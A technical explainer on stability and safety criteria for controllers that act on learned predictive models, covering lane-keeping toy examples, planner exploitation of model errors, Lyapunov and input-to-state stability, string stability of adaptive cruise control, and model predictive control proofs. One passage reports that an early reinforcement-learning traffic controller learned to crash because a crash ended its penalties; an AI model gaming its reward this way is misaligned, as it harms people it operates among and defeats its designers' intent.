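# Stability criteria for autonomous systems that act on learned predictive models

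## The feedback loop around a learned predictor

Control engineers call a system stable if a small push away from its intended condition has only small consequences. If the system also returns to that condition by itself, they call it asymptotically stable. A pendulum hanging in air settles back after a push, but a broom balanced upright on a palm falls unless someone keeps moving the palm. A stability criterion is a condition that engineers can check in advance and that rules out runaway behaviour if it holds. Such criteria matter for automated cars, drones and robots because many of them choose their actions with a model learned from data, and the model is never exactly right. The criteria therefore need to address how wrong the model can be, and in which ways, before the system becomes unstable.

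The *state* of a lane-keeping car is the set of numbers that its next movement depends on, here its distance from the lane's centre, its heading and its speed. Its *action* is the steering and pedal command. The *plant* is the physical system under control, which includes the tyres, the steering column and the grip of the road. The *controller* is the rule that turns a state into an action. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) writes the plant as xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), where x is the state, u the action, w a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and k counts time steps. The controller is then a function u = π(x), which machine-learning researchers usually call a policy.

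When the car drifts left, the controller steers right, the sensors measure the new position, and the controller uses that measurement to compute the next action. This return path is *feedback*, and the plant (here, the car) and controller together form the *closed loop*. An open loop lacks the return path. *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020), a set of lecture slides from Lund University, notes that feedback can damp disturbances and stabilise aircraft but may also cause instability. For example, a driver who turns the wheel too far at each correction swings across the lane in wider and wider arcs, even though the car might have gone fairly straight with the wheel held still.

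A *learned predictor* is a model fitted to data that forecasts the next states of the machine or of its surroundings. Schoellig and colleagues describe the usual method. Engineers record states and actions, then adjust a function, often a neural network added to a physics formula, to minimize its average squared error in predicting the next recorded state. They keep some recordings out of the fitting and measure the error on those. People tend to quote this error, called the test error.

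### What the predictor forecasts

Some predictors forecast the vehicle's own motion, such as where the car will be in a tenth of a second given its speed and steering angle. A planner needs this to know which paths the car can physically follow. It tries out candidate actions on the model, adds up the penalties for each resulting path and keeps the path with the lowest total. The model doesn't have to be learned. In its driving experiments, *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard formula that treats the car as a bicycle, and uses learning to forecast the motion of other road users.

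The predictors of road users' movements that Bouzidi and colleagues tested take one second of observed movement plus a map, and return several possible paths for a car or pedestrian over the next six seconds, each with a probability. Their two planners treat these paths as areas to avoid. One uses only the most probable path and relies on frequent replanning to correct mistakes. The other makes separate plans for different possible paths, all beginning with the same movements, so that the car can delay choosing between them until the situation is clearer.

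The remaining kind of predictor forecasts future sensor data, such as the next camera images, or a *latent state*, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image and that no engineer has defined. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, calls both "world models". Predicted images can serve as a simulator. Latent forecasts are mostly used for planning. In the systems that *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) examines, the user supplies a picture of the goal, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted latent state ends up closest to that of the picture.

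### A tiny test error and a runaway state

One small system is enough to show what can go wrong with any of these. Let the state be a single number x, say the car's offset from the lane centre, and let x⁺ be its value one step later:

x⁺ = 2x + bu

Without any action, the offset doubles at each step, which is closer to the behavior of a broom balanced on a palm than to that of a road car. The true value of b is 1, but the learned model has b = 0.5, so it predicts half the action's real effect.

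The engineers tested the model on recordings with x between −1 and 1 and actions between −0.01 and 0.01. The prediction error on this data is 0.5 × |u|, which is at most 0.005, while the next state ranges up to about 2. If states and actions are spread evenly over those ranges, the model accounts for more than 99.999% of the variation in the next state.

Even a competent fit can estimate b as 0.5 when its true value is 1. Suppose each recorded next state carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and someone fits b to 300 samples by least squares. Actions this small hardly move the state, so the standard error of the estimate is 0.5, and an estimate of 0.5 is only one standard error below the true value.

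Now someone uses the model to design a controller. The obvious choice is u = −4x, because the model then predicts a next state of 2x + 0.5 × (−4x) = 0, which is a return to the centre in one step from any starting point. The real plant's next state is 2x − 4x = −2x.

| Step | State | Action | Predicted next state | Real next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | −2 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
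| 2 | 4 | −16 | 0 | −8 |

Without any steering, the sequence would have been 1, 2, 4, 8, so the controller has only made the car alternate sides as it leaves the road.

The model x⁺ = 3x + 1.5u does much worse on the same recordings. Its error reaches 1.005, about two hundred times that of the first model. This model predicts that the action u = −2x will bring the state to zero. The same action also brings the real plant's state to zero, since 2x − 2x = 0, so the controller works perfectly despite the model's poor test score. The errors in the model's two coefficients cancel whenever u = −2x, which can't be inferred from the test score.

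Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers optimise a model for one-step prediction in the hope of improving control, but in the paper's experiments better prediction did not always come with better control. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) describes both cases in the toy example. A controller may seek out the few states where an accurate model errs, or it may act in ways that never expose a poor model's faults.

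The same lesson appears in control textbooks for systems that involve no learning. An example by Åström and Murray, reproduced in JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, compares P₁ = 100/(s + 1) and P₂ = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²). These transfer functions describe how a system responds to an input, and the extra factor in P₂ represents two short lags. *Control Theory Tutorial* plots both systems' responses with and without feedback. Without feedback, they respond almost alike. When the output is fed straight back, P₁ settles and P₂ oscillates with growing amplitude. (P₂ fails Routh's criterion, a pencil-and-paper test on the coefficients of the closed loop, because 0.0506 × 1.05 is less than 0.000625 × 101.) A third system in the example, P₃ = 100/(s − 1), diverges without feedback but settles almost exactly like P₁ with it.

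The effect also appears in traffic, though it is milder. Bouzidi and colleagues connected their predictors to planners in a simulator built on recorded drives, and found that a more accurate predictor did not always make the car drive better. In some cases, networks with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well or better. The other cars in that simulator replayed their recorded tracks, so their reactions cannot explain the result. Bouzidi and colleagues point instead to the consistency of successive forecasts, which a test on single forecasts does not measure. Where other road users do react, *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) identifies their reactions as the main reason accuracy on a fixed dataset diverges from driving performance.

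### The controller leaves the data

The action in the first row of the table is −4, which is 400 times larger in magnitude than the largest action in the test data, 0.01. The model's prediction error of 2 is also 400 times the tested bound. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. In many applications it has an outside cause, as when a car trained in California meets snow. Here the controller causes it by acting in a different way from the one recorded in the training data.

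The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that a learned model cannot be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and that coverage is hard to define for cameras or lidar because every image is far from every other. Planning over many steps makes the problem worse. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that a planner feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one, so even small initial errors accumulate.

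*Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) shows why checking one step at a time is not enough to keep a controller within the data. A state can lie well within the data even though every action available from it eventually leads out. In the toy system, with actions no larger than 0.01, the controller can hold the real plant's state only if |x| is at most 0.01. From any larger offset, the doubling moves the state further than the action can correct, and the state eventually passes 1. The controller therefore cannot avoid leaving the data from about 99% of the states in the test data.

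The state can also move away from the target without leaving the data. If the loop starts at x = 0.001, the action is −0.004, well inside the tested range, and the prediction error is 0.002, below the tested bound of 0.005. Yet the state doubles in magnitude, to −0.002. Close to the target, an error that is negligible on the scale of the dataset can be larger than the state itself, so an absolute error bound alone cannot establish convergence to zero.

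### Search selects the favourable errors

Choosing the action with the smallest predicted next offset also gives the controller u = −4x. At x = 1, the model predicts an offset of 0 for the action −4 and 1 for the action −2. In reality, −2 gives an offset of 0, and −4 gives an offset of 2 on the other side. The model ranks the two actions in the wrong order, so a planner that only compares predicted offsets picks −4 instead of −2.

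This can be expected even from models with no systematic bias. Suppose a planner compares 300 plans that are all equally good, and the model's error on each is random and averages zero. The plan with the best predicted score will typically look nearly three standard deviations better than it is, because the search selects the most favourable error. Roboticists call this *model exploitation*, which *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) defines as optimisation finding the regions where an imperfect model is erroneously optimistic. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), for example, a robot had to swing a ball on a string into a cup, and the planner tried to bring the ball in through the bottom of the cup because the learned model allowed it.

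Tian and colleagues measured the effect by running a planner for longer and executing its plan after every round of search. Their main planner, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones around those, and repeats. On a task where a simulated agent must get through a door in a wall, the share of executed plans that reached the goal rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, even while the success rate dropped.

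A further experiment tested the obvious remedy of forcing every action into the range of the training data. On the wall task, the final plan then failed on 37% of the problems that had been solved at some point, down from 52%. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, the failure rate stayed at 16%, since only 3% of the actions had been outside the range. The bad plans on that task combined familiar actions into sequences that the model mispredicted, so a planner can exploit a model's errors without using any unusual action.

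How general is this? *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies a definition and a theorem. A model is exploitable if there are two policies that it ranks in the opposite order to reality. For systems with finitely many states and actions, any model that does not reproduce the true ranking exactly is exploitable once the set of policies is rich enough (setting aside degenerate cases where all policies score the same). That sounds more alarming than it is, because a reversal between two nearly equal policies counts too. The more useful result allows reversals up to a size ε, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and gives the longest planning horizon for which no larger reversal can occur:

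H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Here δ is the model's largest error over all states and actions. For ε = 1, an error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101, so reducing the error by a factor of 100 makes the horizon roughly ten times as long. A test set can't establish δ, because it contains only the states and actions that someone recorded.

Not every planner is affected. In Tian and colleagues' study, seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner ended up failing between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some earlier point. The other six lost at most 8%, and two of those lost none. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small gaps between predicted and actual returns on one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and suggests that the likely reasons are a short planning horizon and replanning at every step. *Successive Convexification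 in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner it compared predicted better results than it achieved, but by nearly the same amount. It found no evidence that its combined planner, which adds gradient-based optimisation to random sampling, exploited the model more than sampling alone.

These results are reassuring about particular tasks, but short horizons and replanning seem a weak argument for safety in general. The controller u = −4x has both, since it looks one step ahead and computes a new action from the true state every time, and the state still doubles. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), which concerns a learned score for robot behaviour rather than a learned model of motion, even describes plans that look good when first made but do not hold up once the planner replans. More intensive search lowered the true return on all but one task in that study.

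In the toy example, the model had a test error of 0.005 and the controller looked sensible and received fresh feedback at every step, but the car still left the road. What else would the engineers have needed to know about the model and the controller to rule out this failure?

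## Stability and safety: what each criterion promises

The engineers in the toy example would have had to decide what counts as a failure before they could rule it out. Control theory has several definitions of good behaviour, each of which applies to the closed loop as a whole. A controller can satisfy one definition while violating another. Schoellig and colleagues set out most of these definitions in a common notation.

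With the true value b = 1, the plant is x⁺ = 2x + u, and the controller u = −gx gives x⁺ = (2 − g)x. Three values of g show the basic differences between the criteria.

| Action | Closed loop | States from x = 1 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −4x | x⁺ = −2x | 1, −2, 4, −8 | unstable |
| u = −3x | x⁺ = −x | 1, −1, 1, −1 | stable, not asymptotically stable |
| u = −1.5x | x⁺ = 0.5x | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | asymptotically stable |

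The learned model, with b = 0.5, predicts x⁺ = 1.25x for the action u = −1.5x. An engineer who trusted the model would therefore reject this controller, although it works.

### Returning after a push

An *equilibrium* x̄ is a state where the loop stays if nothing disturbs it. In the example it is the lane centre, x̄ = 0. The equilibrium is *stable* if there are a radius r > 0 and a function γ such that

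|x_k − x̄| ≤ γ(|x₀ − x̄|) for every step k

whenever the starting state x₀ is closer to x̄ than r. The function γ has to be continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero. In other words, anyone who wants the state to stay within a centimetre of the target for ever can have that by starting close enough. For u = −3x, γ(d) = d will do.

For *asymptotic stability*, a function β(|x₀ − x̄|, k) replaces γ. Like γ, it grows with the starting distance, but it shrinks to zero as k increases. For u = −1.5x, β is 0.5ᵏ|x₀|. Convergence alone would be a weaker property. For example, a car might correct every offset, however tiny, by driving round the block and rejoining the lane at its centre. The car converges, but it isn't stable, because even the smallest starting offset takes it far from the lane.

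These definitions are local, and the radius r may be very small. The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the loop converges to the target. Suppose the steering in the example cannot exceed |u| = 1, so the controller applies −1.5x up to that limit and then stays at it. From x = 0.9 the states are 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and so on towards zero. From x = 1.1 they are 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6. The region of attraction is the open interval from −1 to 1, and no change of gain can enlarge it, because at |x| = 1 full steering only just cancels the drift.

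### Lyapunov's direct method

In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove stability by checking single steps instead of simulating every starting state forever. His method uses a function V of the state that lies between two functions of the distance to the target, α₁ and α₂. Both start at zero and increase without limit, so V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If ΔV, the change in V over one step of the loop, is at most zero at every state around the target, the target is stable. If V falls at each step by at least α₃(|x − x̄|), where α₃ is another such function, the target is asymptotically stable.

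The proof is short. With the target at zero and V never rising,

α₁(|x_k|) ≤ V(x_k) ≤ V(x₀) ≤ α₂(|x₀|).

So a small starting distance means a small V at all later steps, and a small V means a small distance. To prove convergence, suppose the state stayed further than some ε from the target forever. V would then fall by at least α₃(ε) at every step and eventually become negative, which is impossible. The state must therefore come within ε of the target, however small ε is, and it stays close afterwards because V doesn't rise.

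V = |x| is a Lyapunov function for x⁺ = 0.5x, since ΔV = −0.5|x|. It also gives the region of attraction when steering is limited, because |x| shrinks from every non-zero state between −1 and 1 but not from any state beyond that range.

The distance to the target isn't always a suitable V, though, because it can grow at first even when the loop is asymptotically stable. Suppose that at each step a car's heading error halves, and its new offset is half the old offset plus twice the old heading error. Starting on the centre line with a heading error of 1, the car has offsets of 0, 2, 2, 1.5 and 1. The function V = |offset| + 8|heading error| falls throughout, from 8 to 6, 4, 2.5 and 1.5, and from any starting point it loses at least a quarter of its value at each step. Lyapunov's theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the 8, and someone who fails to find a V still doesn't know whether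 the loop is stable.

### Disturbances that never stop

Real roads keep pushing. With a disturbance w, the loop under u = −1.5x becomes x⁺ = 0.5x + w, and V = |x| satisfies

ΔV ≤ −0.5|x| + |w|.

V still falls whenever |x| is more than twice |w|, but closer to the centre it can rise. Writing out the steps shows where the state ends up:

x_k = 0.5ᵏx₀ + w_{k−1} + 0.5w_{k−2} + 0.25w_{k−3} + …

The weights on the disturbances add up to less than 2, so

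|x_k| ≤ 0.5ᵏ|x₀| + 2 sup|w|,

where sup|w| is the largest disturbance so far. A loop with a bound of this shape is *input-to-state stable* (ISS). In general, a fading term β(|x₀|, k) stands for the effect of the start, and a term γ(sup|w|), zero when there is no disturbance, stands for the rest. If gusts never exceed 0.05, the car ends up within 0.1 of the centre, and a steady push of 0.05 holds it at exactly 0.1, so the factor 2 cannot be improved. The definition covers every starting state, which limited steering makes impossible in this example. Engineers then state the bound for a given set of starts and a given largest disturbance.

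Schoellig and colleagues include model error in the disturbance w, together with wind and bumps. This is convenient, but the resulting ISS bound is useful only when a separate argument limits w. For the car, the learned model predicts x⁺ = 0 under u = −4x, but the real loop is x⁺ = −2x, so w = −2x. The ISS bound, |x_k| ≤ sup|w|, holds at every step even as the car leaves the road, because w grows with the state.

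*Practical stability* is a weaker property that requires only convergence to a neighbourhood of the target. Suppose the steering motor in the example can only move in steps of 0.1, so it rounds the command −1.5x to the nearest step. From x = 0.01 the command rounds to zero, and the offset doubles twice to 0.04. The motor then acts and overshoots to −0.02, and the state cycles through −0.04, 0.02, 0.04 and −0.02 without end, even with no wind. The car stays near the centre line but never settles on it. An ISS loop with a bounded disturbance is always practically stable, and ISS also specifies how the neighbourhood shrinks as the disturbance does.

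Some disturbances, such as Gaussian noise, have no largest value. Over a long enough drive, sup|w| exceeds any limit, so the ISS bound is of no use. Schoellig and colleagues therefore also define stability for averages. A target is *asymptotically stable in expectation* if the distance from it, averaged over the noise, stays below a bound β that fades to zero. The *robust* version adds a constant that depends on the noise variance. For independent noise with mean zero and variance σ², the average change in V = x² is −0.75x² + σ², so the long-run average of x² is at most 4σ²/3.

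For σ = 0.05, the standard deviation of the offset settles at about 0.058. If the lane edge is at 0.25, the car is stable in expectation but still over the edge in roughly one step out of 67,000, or about once every two hours at ten steps a second.

### Safety is about where the state may go

In control theory, safety means that the state and action stay within given limits at all times, such as lane edges, the positions of other cars and the range of the steering. This is narrower than what a regulator means by a safe car. A car that is within its limits now can still be unsafe. In the example with |u| ≤ 1, if the edge of the road is at |x| = 5, a car at x = 1.1 is well inside the edge. But it starts outside the region of attraction, so it crosses the edge after six steps, even under full corrective steering.

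The definitions therefore concern sets of states. A set is *forward invariant* if the closed loop never leaves it after starting inside it. A set is *control invariant* if, from each of its states, at least one permitted action keeps the next state in the set. Forward invariance depends on the particular controller, whereas control invariance depends only on the plant and its limits. In the example, the largest control invariant set within the road is the interval from −1 to 1, which shrinks to ±0.95 with gusts of up to 0.05. A system is safe if it starts in a forward invariant set that lies within the limits.

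A forward invariant set doesn't need a target. Stability does involve one, but it doesn't guarantee that the path there is clear. Suppose a car starts at x = 1 with u = −1.5x, and an obstacle occupies the offsets between 0.4 and 0.6. The next state is 0.5, so the car hits the obstacle even though the loop is asymptotically stable and V has fallen from 1 to 0.5, as the theorem requires.

The opposite case is the controller u = −3x, which makes the car weave between 1 and −1 for ever. Every interval from −c to c is forward invariant, so with the lane edge at 1.5 the car is safe, even though it never converges. But if pushes of 0.05 arrive in time with the weaving, each adds to the last, and after ten steps the car reaches the edge. The loop with rounded steering also weaves for ever, but the same pushes could take it no further than 0.2, because its controller pulls the state inwards whenever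 the offset is large. Engineers who care only about staying in the lane therefore still want some form of convergence, because without it small disturbances can accumulate.

### Stable cars in an unstable column

In a single-lane column of cars with adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed or a set gap to the car ahead, each car can be asymptotically stable by itself, meaning that it returns to its proper gap once the car ahead returns to a steady speed. But if each car also brakes slightly harder than the one in front, so that a dip in speed becomes 1.1 times as deep with each car, then after 20 cars the dip is 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times as deep. If the driver at the front slows by 5 mph, the twentieth follower slows by more than 33 mph. Every car eventually recovers, so a test on any single car would show nothing alarming.

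Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, distinguish plant stability from string stability. A system is plant stable if its equilibrium is asymptotically stable without outside disturbances. It is string stable if a disturbance to the head vehicle shrinks by the time it reaches the tail. Loss of string stability can produce a phantom jam, a wave of braking with no visible cause.

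They tested seven 2018 models from two makes, ranging from a compact hatchback to a full-size SUV. A lead car drove set speed profiles and the test car followed with its ACC on, over more than 1,200 miles in total. The manufacturers' software was a black box, so the team fitted a simple model to the recordings:

acceleration = k₁(s − η − t_h·v) + k₂(v_lead − v)

Here s is the gap, η the gap at standstill, v the car's speed and t_h the target time gap. The gains k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the system reacts to an error in the gap and to a speed difference, and the full model adds a sensor delay of up to about a second. All seven cars were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following settings.

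A rough hand calculation supports this result. Without the delay, a car damps waves of every frequency exactly when k₁t_h² + 2k₂t_h ≥ 2, and any delay makes the condition harder to meet. For the fourteen sets of fitted values, the left side is between 0.30 and 0.89, well below 2. With the gains fitted to one of the sedans at its shortest setting, the time gap would have to rise from 0.8 to about 2.5 seconds to meet the condition, even if the sensors had no delay.

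Gunter and colleagues then put seven cars of that sedan model behind a lead car on a real road. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one ahead, and the last fell below 25 mph, where its ACC switched off and handed control to the driver. The 6 mph drop had grown to 25 mph, a factor of about 1.2 per car. In simulation, the fitted model slowed the last car only to about 33 mph, so the fits seem to understate how much the slowdown grows, at least for this sedan.

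The result concerns only 2018 cars, and the team did not compare them with human drivers, who also cause phantom jams and may well amplify them more. String instability also doesn't mean that every disturbance grows. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) had also found a 2015 luxury electric car string unstable, but in their simulations, columns of moderate size damped some disturbances.

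### The trial on Interstate 24

A car programmed differently might absorb a wave instead of amplifying it. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports ring-road experiments showing that one automated car among human drivers could remove stop-and-go waves. The controllers were simple hand-written rules. A much larger trial followed near Nashville, with 100 cars in ordinary traffic. It ran during the morning rush hour from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to Caltrans' *A Roadmap For Flow Smoothing Via Connected And Automated Vehicles(CAV) In California*.

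In the system that Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a central server combined traffic data about three minutes old with reports that the cars sent every second, and gave each car a target speed. An onboard controller then turned the target into commands for that make of car. This design let the team swap controllers overnight based on the previous day's results. Lee and colleagues concede that swapping parts merely because their interfaces match may subtly affect stability.

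Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) trained one of the controllers, a neural network, by trial and error in a simulator (*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*). Its reward penalized fuel use by the car and those behind it, hard acceleration, departures from the target speed, and gaps that were too short or too long. In early versions, the simulated cars learned to crash because a crash ended the penalties. The version used on the road did not receive the distance to the car ahead. It could smooth traffic only by changing the speed and gap settings of the factory ACC, which it could not override and which remained responsible for avoiding collisions.

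In simulation, fuel economy in congested traffic rose by 9.1% when the network drove 4% of the cars behind a recorded speed trace from the same road. For the field test, brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the team's own blog post, gives energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars. That figure is second-hand and should carry little weight until someone checks it against the underlying analysis. Energy use is also an indirect sign of string stability. A direct test would compare the depth of a braking wave ahead of a controlled car with its depth behind the car.

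The road is equipped for such a test. According to *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025), 276 cameras record the path of every vehicle along 4.2 miles of it. That later project put learned control into the speed-limit signs above the road and used the recordings to study how well the signs warned drivers. It addressed the same waves but did not test whether a column of automated cars damps them.

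### Driving without a fixed target

Most of these definitions need an equilibrium, and a car on a winding road in traffic rarely has one. The right position and speed change from second to second. The usual reply is to study *tracking*. A planner supplies a reference path r_k, and the engineer asks whether the error e_k = x_k − r_k converges to zero. In the example, the action

u = (r_{k+1} − 2r_k) − 1.5(x_k − r_k)

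moves the plant along the path with its first bracket and corrects deviations with its second. Substituting it gives e⁺ = 0.5e + w, the same loop as before, so everything that held for the lane centre now holds for a moving target.

However, the first bracket depends on the model. Suppose the car must hold r = 1 to pass a cyclist. The correct steady action is −1, but a controller using a model with b = 0.5 applies −2. The extra −1 acts as a constant disturbance, and the error settles at −2. The car then drives at x = −1, which is the intended distance from the centre but on the wrong side.

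Tracking error also doesn't measure the quality of the path. Many planners start each new path at the car's current position, which resets the error to zero, so a car could drift into the next lane while its tracking error stays small.

*Incremental stability* requires any two trajectories of the same loop under the same disturbances to converge to each other, so it needs no reference. For two copies of x⁺ = 0.5x + w, the difference halves at each step whatever w is. If the disturbances differ, the gap between the trajectories after k steps is at most 0.5ᵏ times the starting gap plus twice the largest difference between the disturbances. Schoellig and colleagues point out that, with a learned model, one trajectory can be the model's prediction and the other the real motion, so the bound limits how far the two can differ.

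Incremental stability is too strong a requirement for driving as a whole. A car can pass an obstacle in the middle of the road on the left or the right, and two cars that start a few centimetres apart can reasonably choose different sides. Forcing their paths to converge would steer one of them into the obstacle. The requirement makes sense for following a path after the car has chosen a side, but hardly for making that choice.

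No single criterion suits driving, but tracking and invariance work well together. If |w| never exceeds 0.05 and the car starts on its reference, the error always stays within 0.1, because an error of at most 0.1 leads to a next error of at most 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.1. Any reference that stays at least 0.1 away from every obstacle and lane edge is then safe to follow. The planner still has to find such a reference each time it plans, and it may have driven the car into a position where none exists.

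## Predictive control when the model is correct

A planner is *recursively feasible* if having a permitted plan now guarantees one at every later step. Engineers can prove recursive feasibility and stability for model predictive control (MPC). The proof needs conditions on the planning problem, because a planner with a perfect model can still drive the state away from the target.

MPC repeats three steps. It measures the state x. It then searches for the N actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} with the lowest total cost

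ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + V_f(x_N),

where x₀ = x, the model supplies the later states, and all states and actions must stay within their limits. Finally, it applies u₀, discards the other actions and starts again from the next measurement. N is the *horizon*. The *stage cost* ℓ penalises distance from the target and control effort at each step, and the *terminal cost* V_f stands in for everything that happens after the plan ends.

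### Optimal plans that lead off the road

Take the plant x⁺ = 2x + u, a horizon of one step and the cost u² + P(x⁺)², where P is the weight on the next offset. The cheapest action is u = −2Px/(1 + P), and the closed loop is

x⁺ = 2x/(1 + P).

For P = 0.5, the offset grows by a factor of 1.33 at every step. At x = 1, the planner's objective is 4 for a full correction and 1.33 in total for the action −0.67, which leaves the car at 1.33. The planner correctly picks the action with the lower value. At the next step, it has the same choice at a larger offset and again puts off most of the correction.

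The loop converges only if P is greater than 1. A systematic way to choose P is to make it account for all future costs. With stage cost x² + u² and optimal control over an infinite horizon, the total cost from x is Px² for some P. The current state contributes x², and the minimum cost of the action and everything afterwards is 4Px²/(1 + P). So P = 1 + 4P/(1 + P), which gives P = 2 + √5 ≈ 4.24. The one-step planner with this weight produces x⁺ ≈ 0.38x.

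Limits on steering and position can also make a planner fail, even when its model is exact. If |u| ≤ 1 and the road's edge is at |x| = 5, full steering cannot keep the car that starts at x = 1.1 on the road. A planner with a two-step horizon that checks only whether its predicted states are on the road still finds a permitted plan there. Even if it steers back as hard as it can, the car reaches x = 2.6, where no permitted plan remains because the next two states are at best 4.2 and 7.4. The planner fails because its horizon is too short.

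### The terminal conditions

The standard remedy requires every plan to end in a *terminal set* X_f around the target, from which a simple known controller could take over. Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, a set of lecture slides, gives the condition as follows. For every x in X_f, there must be a permitted action κ_f(x) that keeps the next state in X_f and satisfies

V_f(next state) ≤ V_f(x) − ℓ(x, κ_f(x)).

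In words, the terminal cost must fall by at least the stage cost that the terminal controller incurs.

For the toy plant with |u| ≤ 1, V_f(x) = 4.24x² and κ_f(x) = −1.62x satisfy the condition with equality. The controller κ_f satisfies the steering limit only where |x| ≤ 0.618, so X_f = [−0.618, 0.618]. A one-step plan can reach X_f from any offset up to 0.81. Two steps extend this range to 0.90, three steps extend it to 0.95, and longer plans bring it closer to 1. The planner would immediately reject a start at 1.1, whatever the horizon.

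A run from x = 0.9 with a two-step horizon looks like this:

| State | Planned actions | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1, −1 | 4.97 |
| 0.8 | −1, −0.97 | 3.16 |
| 0.6 | −0.97, −0.37 | 1.52 |
| 0.23 | −0.37, −0.14 | 0.22 |

The first action in each row is the second action of the row above. The planner keeps the unused part of its old plan and adds one action at the end, which in this example always comes from the terminal controller. In general, the new optimal plan may differ, but the proof relies on the extended old plan still being available.

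### The proof

V_N(x) is the cost of the best plan from x. Rawlings assumes that the plant and the costs are continuous, that the set of actions is closed and bounded, and that the stage cost is at least α₁(|x|), with α₁ as in Lyapunov's theorem. The target is zero and lies in the interior of X_f.

Suppose the best plan from x is u₀, …, u_{N−1}, ending at x_N in X_f. After the plant has executed u₀, it is at x₁, exactly as predicted. The shifted plan

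u₁, …, u_{N−1}, κ_f(x_N)

is permitted from there. Its first N − 1 actions pass through states that the old plan had already checked, and its last action stays in X_f. So a permitted plan exists at the next step, and the same reasoning applies at each step after that. This proves recursive feasibility, and it also proves that the car respects its limits for ever. Predictive safety filters rely on the same kind of terminal set, as Schoellig and colleagues explain.

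Now compare the costs. The shifted plan no longer pays for the first step. It pays for one new step at the end, and its terminal cost applies to a new final state x_{N+1}. Its total is therefore

V_N(x) − ℓ(x, u₀) + [ℓ(x_N, κ_f(x_N)) + V_f(x_{N+1}) − V_f(x_N)].

The terminal condition says that the bracket is at most zero. The best plan from x₁ cannot cost more than the shifted one, so

V_N(x₁) ≤ V_N(x) − ℓ(x, u₀) ≤ V_N(x) − α₁(|x|).

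The cost of the best plan falls at every step, as a Lyapunov function must. It is also at least α₁(|x|) because it includes the first stage cost.

The theorem also needs an upper bound on V_N. Within X_f, the terminal controller could run for all N steps. Adding up its stage costs and applying the terminal condition at each step shows that this plan's total cost is at most V_f(x), so V_N(x) ≤ V_f(x), which is small near the target. Outside X_f, V_N only has to be bounded near each state and may be discontinuous. Rawlings warns of confusion in the MPC literature about what this last step requires.

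The target is therefore asymptotically stable, and its region of attraction contains every state from which the planner can find a plan. The version of the theorem in *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) also bounds performance. Adding up the decreases in V_N shows that the car's total cost over its whole future is at most the cost of its first plan, which is 4.97 in the example.

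V_f and X_f are hard to find for nonlinear plants. Engineers often approximate the plant by a linear one near the target, but this tends to give a small terminal set that short plans cannot reach from far away. *Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates* (Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a neural network on earlier runs, uses it as both terminal cost and terminal set, and refines it after each run. The guarantee requires the terminal conditions to hold throughout the set, but training checks them only at sampled points.

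### A long horizon instead

MPC can also be stable without any terminal cost or set if the horizon is long enough. For the toy plant without limits and with the stage cost x² + u², the closed loop is x⁺ = 2x for a horizon of one, x⁺ = x for two, x⁺ = 0.5x for three and x⁺ = 0.4x for four. The shortest stabilizing horizon is therefore three, but it rises to six if the weight on x² drops from 1 to 0.01.

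To prove stability in general, one assumes that there is a constant γ such that, for every horizon and every state x, the best plan costs at most γ times the smallest possible stage cost at x. Getting home must, in other words, be cheap relative to the cost of being away. Each step of an optimal plan then uses up at least a fraction 1/γ of the cost still to come, so the last step of a long plan costs very little. Extending the plan by one more step adds at most γ − 1 times that small amount. Working this through, V_N falls at every step if

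(γ − 1)^N < γ^{N−2}.

For the toy plant, γ is 4.24 and the condition requires a horizon of at least 11 steps, although 3 are enough. With the lower weight of 0.01, γ is about 300 and the condition requires more than 3,400 steps, although 6 are enough. A tuned horizon may therefore work well even when it is much too short for this condition to guarantee stability.

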